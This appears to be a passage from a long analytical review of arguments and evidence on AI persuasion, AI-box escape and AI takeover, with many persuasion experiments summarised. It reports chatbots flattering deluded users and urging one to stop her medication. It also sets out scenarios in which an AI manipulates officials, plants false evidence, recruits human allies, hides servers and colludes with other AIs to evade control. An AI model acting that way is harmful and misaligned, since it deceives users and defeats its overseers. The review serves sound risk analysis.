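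### AI-induced psychosis

The book's website also discusses real people whom chatbots have harmed. MIRI's *AI-Induced Psychosis*, written in August 2025, collects press reports about people who developed delusions during long conversations with AI. In one case, ChatGPT told a mechanic who had been using it for troubleshooting and translation that he was "the spark bearer" and had brought it to life. In another, it convinced a woman with well-managed schizophrenia that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop taking her medication, and she went into crisis. A Reddit thread on the subject in late April drew more than 1,500 replies.

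MIRI's main point is that the models act against what they appear to know is right. When asked in the abstract, ChatGPT will agree that nobody should flatter a person who is losing touch with reality, and it can explain why. But in a long conversation with such a person, it tells them they are brilliant. MIRI compares it to a man named John who says the same sensible things and then flatters his vulnerable friends. MIRI argues that nobody should give John great power, even if his friends would have fallen ill without him.

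The comparison with John is fair as far as trust goes. MIRI also attributes the behavior to "weird, alien drives". A more ordinary explanation is that developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, and people like agreement. OpenAI said that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o "aimed to please the user", to the point of validating doubts and fueling anger. Yudkowsky had predicted something close to this in point 20 of "AGI Ruin", where a model trained on people's ratings learns to exploit their mistakes. A model could learn this behavior without having any strange drives, but it would be no safer to talk to.

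MIRI draws more cautious conclusions about manipulation from the cases. It says that many of the people had no history of mental illness and calls this "a small amount of evidence" about how easily AI might manipulate healthy people. It also says that the models do not seem to be pursuing psychosis as a goal, because when ChatGPT has a hedge fund manager under its influence, it does not get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it.

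The number of reports is weak evidence that chatbots cause psychosis, because chatbots have so many users. MIRI put ChatGPT's daily users at nearly 200 million and noted that about 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives. Spread over sixty years, that would mean about 100,000 episodes a year among those users even if AI contributed nothing. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried to measure the effect of AI by asking his readers about people close to them. His *In Search of AI Psychosis* (2025) estimated one case a year for every 10,000 people on a loose definition, and one for every 100,000 on a strict definition. Among 200 million people, those rates would give 20,000 or 2,000 cases a year. The estimate is rough, since it depends on an unusual group of readers judging other people's mental health.

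OpenAI published a much higher figure in October 2025. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week, or more than half a million of its then 800 million weekly users. But this count includes people who were already ill or would have become ill anyway, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT was the cause.

These rates have different implications for the three claims about persuasion. An AI that wants helpers can talk to everybody and keep whoever responds, so a weakness found in one person in 100,000 would still give it thousands of candidates, although deluded people might make unreliable accomplices. An AI that has to win over one particular operator gains almost nothing from a weakness that rare. The users in these cases were also not resisting, and had usually kept returning to the chatbot because they liked what it told them.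 Allan Brooks, whose case the *New York Times* examined, recovered partly by asking a different chatbot, which quickly identified the claims as baseless. The reporters then found that they could lead the second chatbot into the same behavior. But none of these models was trying to produce a particular result, and one that was might do much better. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* treats influence as a scale, from getting someone to buy a brand of toothpaste to persuading military officials to launch an attack, and the psychosis cases do not show how far up that scale a deliberate effort could get.

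Since the spring of 2025, OpenAI has changed its models to flatter users less. When it introduced GPT-5 that August, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on tests designed to provoke them. In October, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, it said a further update had cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. MIRI had written in August that it would not be surprised to see the problem mostly solved, but that a patch would only hide the weirdness.

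### Objections and replies

A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven. It considers several questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The book's answer to this doubt is a comparison with the chess engine Stockfish, whose opponents can expect to lose without being able to say how. But people are confident in Stockfish because they have watched it win many games, and nobody has watched a superintelligence take over a world. Chess players also start with equal forces. Stockfish can lose to a strong player if it starts without its queen, and Sable, the AI in the book's scenario, starts with handicaps too: it has no body, runs on other people's hardware, and needs to stay hidden. It makes up for these by manipulating people, so whether it would win depends largely on whether the manipulation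 would work.

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, object in *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* that no evidence available before a catastrophe could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. The objection has some force on manipulation. If critics show that one of Sable's schemes would fail, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that it would have used another. If a model shows no talent for manipulation, it may be hiding that talent. And since MIRI said in advance that fixing the flattery would leave its cause in place, OpenAI's progress in reducing flattery cannot count against the theory.

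Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the outcome of a process is sometimes easier to predict than its details. This is true, and it is the point of their chess comparison. MIRI has also made at least one prediction that could fail. It expects that when developers suppress one strange behavior, others will appear. If several generations of more capable models showed no new strange behaviors, that would count against MIRI's view of how training works. It would be much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence could control people, because that depends on human minds as well as on AI.

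### What became of the gatekeeper

In 2002 Yudkowsky set out to show that a superintelligence could talk its way past any gatekeeper. By 2025 that claim was a minor part of the case he and Soares made. MIRI's *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* calls the old idea of boxing "rather quaint" and answers "They won't", because companies already connect their models to the internet, let them run code and give them access to users' email.

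MIRI also argues that boxing would fail even if companies tried it. Suppose an AI may talk only to Alice, who is supposed to use its advice to create new technology. To build things that no human could design, Alice must do many things she does not understand, so the AI acts through her. MIRI says people often misread this as a claim that a smart enough AI could manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper. MIRI thinks such an AI "likely could", but says the argument does not depend on it, because any channel that makes the AI useful also makes it dangerous.

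This settles an ambiguity in "AGI Ruin", where Yudkowsky wrote that a dangerous AI needs only to produce outputs that people look at. The Alice argument relies on people using outputs they cannot check and requires no assumption about how well they resist persuasion. That makes it easier to defend, but it overstates the choice between safety and usefulness, because some valuable outputs are easy to check, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify line by line. Sable's theorems can be checked this way, and the danger in the story comes from the training that followed them.

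The only evidence MIRI gives for "likely could" is a footnote in which Yudkowsky recalls winning an AI-box game. He says only the gatekeeper had money at stake, which is the reverse of his published protocol. He does not mention the two games he lost.

The public matters more in the book than in Yudkowsky's earlier scenarios, and the gatekeeper matters less. In "That Alien Message" and "AGI Ruin", the AI needs its operators, or one stranger willing to mix some vials. In the book, Sable needs millions of users who welcome it into their lives, and later a society that cannot do without it. It influences leaders indirectly, first through lobbyists and then through the epidemic. In SuperSummary's account, it never persuades a head of government to do anything.

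People's attachment to an AI has already changed a company's decision. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. GPT-4o had not planned the protests, and they only delayed its removal from ChatGPT until February 2026.

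## Critics' objections and the evidence on how persuasive AI can be

Critics of Yudkowsky's case have mostly argued that a mind could be far smarter than ours and still fail to get people to do what it wants. Researchers have since run large trials in which chatbots try to change people's minds, and the results don't fully support either side.

### Einstein's cat

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, argued in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, available on his website Idle Words, that intelligence does not give control over other minds. In his example, the physicist Stephen Hawking could study cats for his whole career and still not talk his unwilling cat into a carrier. Albert Einstein could get a cat into one, but only by force, and his intelligence would hardly matter. An AI on a server has no body, so it "would have to talk to people to get what it wants". Cegłowski adds that a mind far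 above ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

MIRI replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that people are easier to influence than cats. People act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so someone who can communicate only by text can persuade, hire or blackmail them. An AI that needed a cat in a carrier could pay a person on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to put it there.

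This answers the claim that an AI without a body would be stuck. But hiring and blackmail are ways of recruiting helpers, and the reply doesn't show that an AI could control someone who refuses. People can also use language to defend themselves, by questioning an AI, comparing notes and warning one another. Cegłowski's doubt that a more intelligent AI would understand people is less convincing now that models learn from human writing.

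Cegłowski's talk also suggests a defense. He describes himself as very easy to persuade, and borrows an idea from Scott Alexander, who noticed in his youth that he believed each crackpot history he read until he read the next. Alexander concluded that he should not trust the feeling of being convinced. In Cegłowski's example, visitors in strange robes give an irrefutable argument that a UFO is coming, and the sensible response is still not to join them. A gatekeeper could likewise refuse a brilliant argument for release. But a gatekeeper who did this would also reject good advice, and would find the policy hardest to follow with an adviser that has usually been right.

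### Vigilance and trust

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much harder to fool than most of us assume. In *Not Born Yesterday*, he argues that they have mechanisms of "open vigilance", which weigh cues about a message and its source to guard against harmful beliefs while still letting good evidence through. He cites the failures of mass persuasion, and the summary of his University of New England talk, also titled *Not Born Yesterday*, gives examples ranging from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns. If he is right, operators who know that an AI is trying to escape have good reason to reject what it tells them.

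However, an AI would not need to persuade the masses, and vigilance can fail in individual cases. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* argues that Mercier underestimates self-interested manipulation. It quotes his view that changing people's minds takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". A very capable assistant could earn that trust and demonstrate that expertise just by doing its job.

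*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum essay from early 2026, describes how this could happen. A politician ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI says that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining the politician. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank report criticizes his record, and angry emails arrive from voters. Much of this evidence comes from the same AI, but the politician has no more reason to suspect this claim than the AI's many surprising claims that proved true.

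The politician in this story is not resisting, so the AI does not have to overcome the politician's vigilance. According to the essay, such an AI could make people believe "slightly crazy" things, but not that 1 + 1 = 3. The scenario is plausible for claims that are hard to check, but less so for an accusation that the politician could test by talking to the adviser.

### Institutions and rivals

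A further objection is that institutions are harder to persuade than individuals. Some prisoners are gifted manipulators with years to work on the same guards, yet prisoners rarely talk their way out. Guards have no authority to free them, and the courts and parole boards that do also consult records and other people. Prisoners do sometimes win over one staff member. In 2015 two murderers at a prison in New York State persuaded an employee, Joyce Mitchell, to smuggle in tools, and they cut their way out. Mitchell failed to arrive with the getaway car, and within about three weeks the police had killed one man and captured the other.

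An AI's chance of talking its way out depends heavily on how many people must agree to release it. Suppose it has a 30% chance of persuading each of five people, and their reactions are independent. It succeeds about 83% of the time if any one of them can release it, but only about 0.2% of the time if all five must agree. Yudkowsky's games tested only a single gatekeeper.

But the five people's reactions would not be independent if they all relied on a report the AI had written. An AI might do most of an institution's research, whereas prisoners don't write the parole board's briefing papers. Requiring several people to agree protects an institution only if some of them get their information from sources other than the AI.

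Whole societies can also resist persuasion. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a friend's objection that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". Just as traders in an efficient financial market have already taken the easy profits, political rivals have already closed off the easy routes to power. People also notice strange events and push back, whereas a computer can be hacked from one minute to the next.

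The essay replies that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte each won over a nation, so a superintelligence could do the same through human proxies. It could support several at once and drop those who made no progress. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and an AI could wait for one too. The essay also suggests that winning over the head of an AI company would be a shorter route. Such people tend to expect good outcomes from AI, and their products already reach hundreds of millions of users.

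The success of these three leaders shows that the market for power is not perfectly efficient, but not that anyone could reliably take control of a nation. Far more people have tried and failed, and none of the three relied on words alone. Bonaparte, for example, commanded an army before he ruled France. Backing many proxies would also increase the risk of exposure, as Sable's many schemes do.

### Chatbots against human persuaders

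Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of trials, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and later published in *Science*. They had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

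Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points. Models told to present facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6, while some psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. The emphasis on facts also made the models less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under that instruction, compared with 78% under others. Telling one model to invent information made it no more persuasive, so the false claims did not seem to be what changed people's opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of the model's claims inaccurate.

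These trials did not compare the models with people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled a small number of studies that did, and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness (0.02 standard deviations). Results varied with the model, the subject and the form of the conversation.

Newer models have since beaten strong human opponents. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, using models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, winners of a tournament among 1,154 online workers, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and the best could win £1,000.

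| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Its advantage disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words almost at once. The limits reduced the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

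This is direct evidence for superhuman persuasion, the middle of the three claims, but only in short text conversations with strangers. In those conversations, AI changed minds more reliably than any group of experts in the trials. Experienced negotiators or trusted friends might do better than the debaters. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

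### From opinions to actions

Changing a rating on a scale takes no effort and may be a poor predictor of what a person will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and presenting facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

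The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An AI recruiting helpers could therefore look for sympathizers and move them to act without converting any opponents. In the 2026 contest with canvassers, AI also raised more money for Save the Children. Each participant could give away part of a £1 bonus, and AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

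A signature and a few pence are small sacrifices. None of these trials tested whether an AI could get a forewarned person to make a large sacrifice that they had resolved not to make.

A quiz experiment comes somewhat closer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and told them their chat partner might not be helpful. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by persuading them, and argued for the wrong answer on a random half of the questions. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone and got 70% right. On the questions where the partner misled quiz takers, accuracy fell to 62% with human partners and 55% with Claude.

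Claude was about twice as harmful as the paid humans, but people still rejected its wrong answers more than half the time. Its lead over the humans was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point with each question after that. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall advantage over the humans, but it was better than them at misleading people.

### Long contact and personal data

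People who fear AI persuasion can object that a short chat with an unfamiliar chatbot doesn't test the main danger, which is an assistant that someone has used and trusted for months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a version of this scenario in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks, and then secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

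After eight weeks, opinion had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question, these effects would be 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten users in the secret group never encountered the topic, but that explains only part of the difference, since the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people the chatbot did reach. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

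The result is good evidence against the idea that an assistant can easily change opinions through passing remarks. It is weaker evidence about a trusted adviser, because the chatbot could mention basic income at most once in a relevant session and its users had no decision to make about it. The politician in the forum essay has asked for advice and must act on it.

The evidence on whether personal data makes AI more persuasive is mixed. In the 2025 trials, giving models information about the listener added only 0.43 points on average. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment with 900 participants, in which GPT-4 with personal data had 81% higher odds of persuading people than humans without it. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. None of these experiments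 gave a model anything like years of someone's private messages, so richer data could still matter.

### Is there a ceiling?

A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives a reason to expect that AI won't become much more persuasive than the best humans. Persuading others has helped people reproduce for a very long time, so evolution has probably made us good at it, but not at advanced mathematics. AI might therefore surpass us in mathematics long before it does in persuasion. The same evolutionary pressure should have made people good at resisting persuasion, which fits Mercier's account.

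The 2026 trials show that AI can be more persuasive in text than the best humans, because no human can write 300 relevant words in a second. But the AI won by supplying more information, and it only tied with the coached debaters when it had to work at their pace. This looks like a familiar kind of persuasion in larger quantities, with no sign of a method that works on people who have decided not to listen.

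Trends in AI development leave open how persuasive AI could become. In the 2025 trials, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. At that rate, doubling a ten-point effect would take more than a millionfold increase. But two same-sized versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage, so better training could bring faster gains. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories that there are hard psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to find methods unlike any these trials measured, and no experiment on present models can rule that out.

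### Whether other AIs would help

People facing a persuasive AI could ask another AI to check what it says. The quiz experiment suggests that exposing an AI's errors would help. After quiz takers confidently recognized one of Claude's answers as wrong, the rate at which they followed its advice fell from 73% to 60%. They did not become warier of human partners in the same situation. Velez and colleagues add that outside auditors could detect secret persuasion by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same questions had changed.

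*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is less hopeful. A second AI must be able to see the lie and be motivated to expose it. If two AIs disagree, a busy official may dismiss the dispute as a glitch or side with the AI they prefer. Officials who distrust all AIs may be at a disadvantage against rivals who don't. Audits are also better at finding a bias that appears in thousands of conversations than a single lie to one important person.

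Competing AI systems could give operators the independent information that protects an institution, unless the AIs cooperate with one another against people. In that case, adding more AIs could make false evidence look stronger.

### Takeover without superhuman persuasion

Some people who fear an AI takeover think it would not require exceptional persuasion. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes only that each AI can do what a skilled person can do remotely, and that the AIs coordinate against humanity.

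In Karnofsky's argument, the danger comes from the number of AI copies that could run at once. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computers used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That would be over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and use it to rent more computers.

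The AIs' main weakness is that people could switch off their servers, so the AIs would need some that were safe from shutdown. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, making it hard for the authorities to recognize an AI headquarters. These are ordinary ways of recruiting and using helpers, and they would remain possible even if no AI ever became more persuasive than a good human fraudster.

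If this argument is right, the limit on how persuasive AI can be matters much less, but the other objections remain. An ally of the AIs might go to the police, and institutions could require checks on who controls large numbers of computers. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people may stay quiet until they see a chance to win together. He also assumes that the AIs cooperate with each other, while the hope of using some AIs to guard against others depends on them not all doing so.

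A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what a persuasive AI would do with power if it still needed people to run the economy. Another answered that it would convince everyone that AI was now safe, speed up the building of robots, and take over once the robots could replace human workers. The AI might not have to do much convincing. Karnofsky expects that, by default, people will create huge numbers of AIs and connect them to robots and weapons on their own initiative, because it is profitable.
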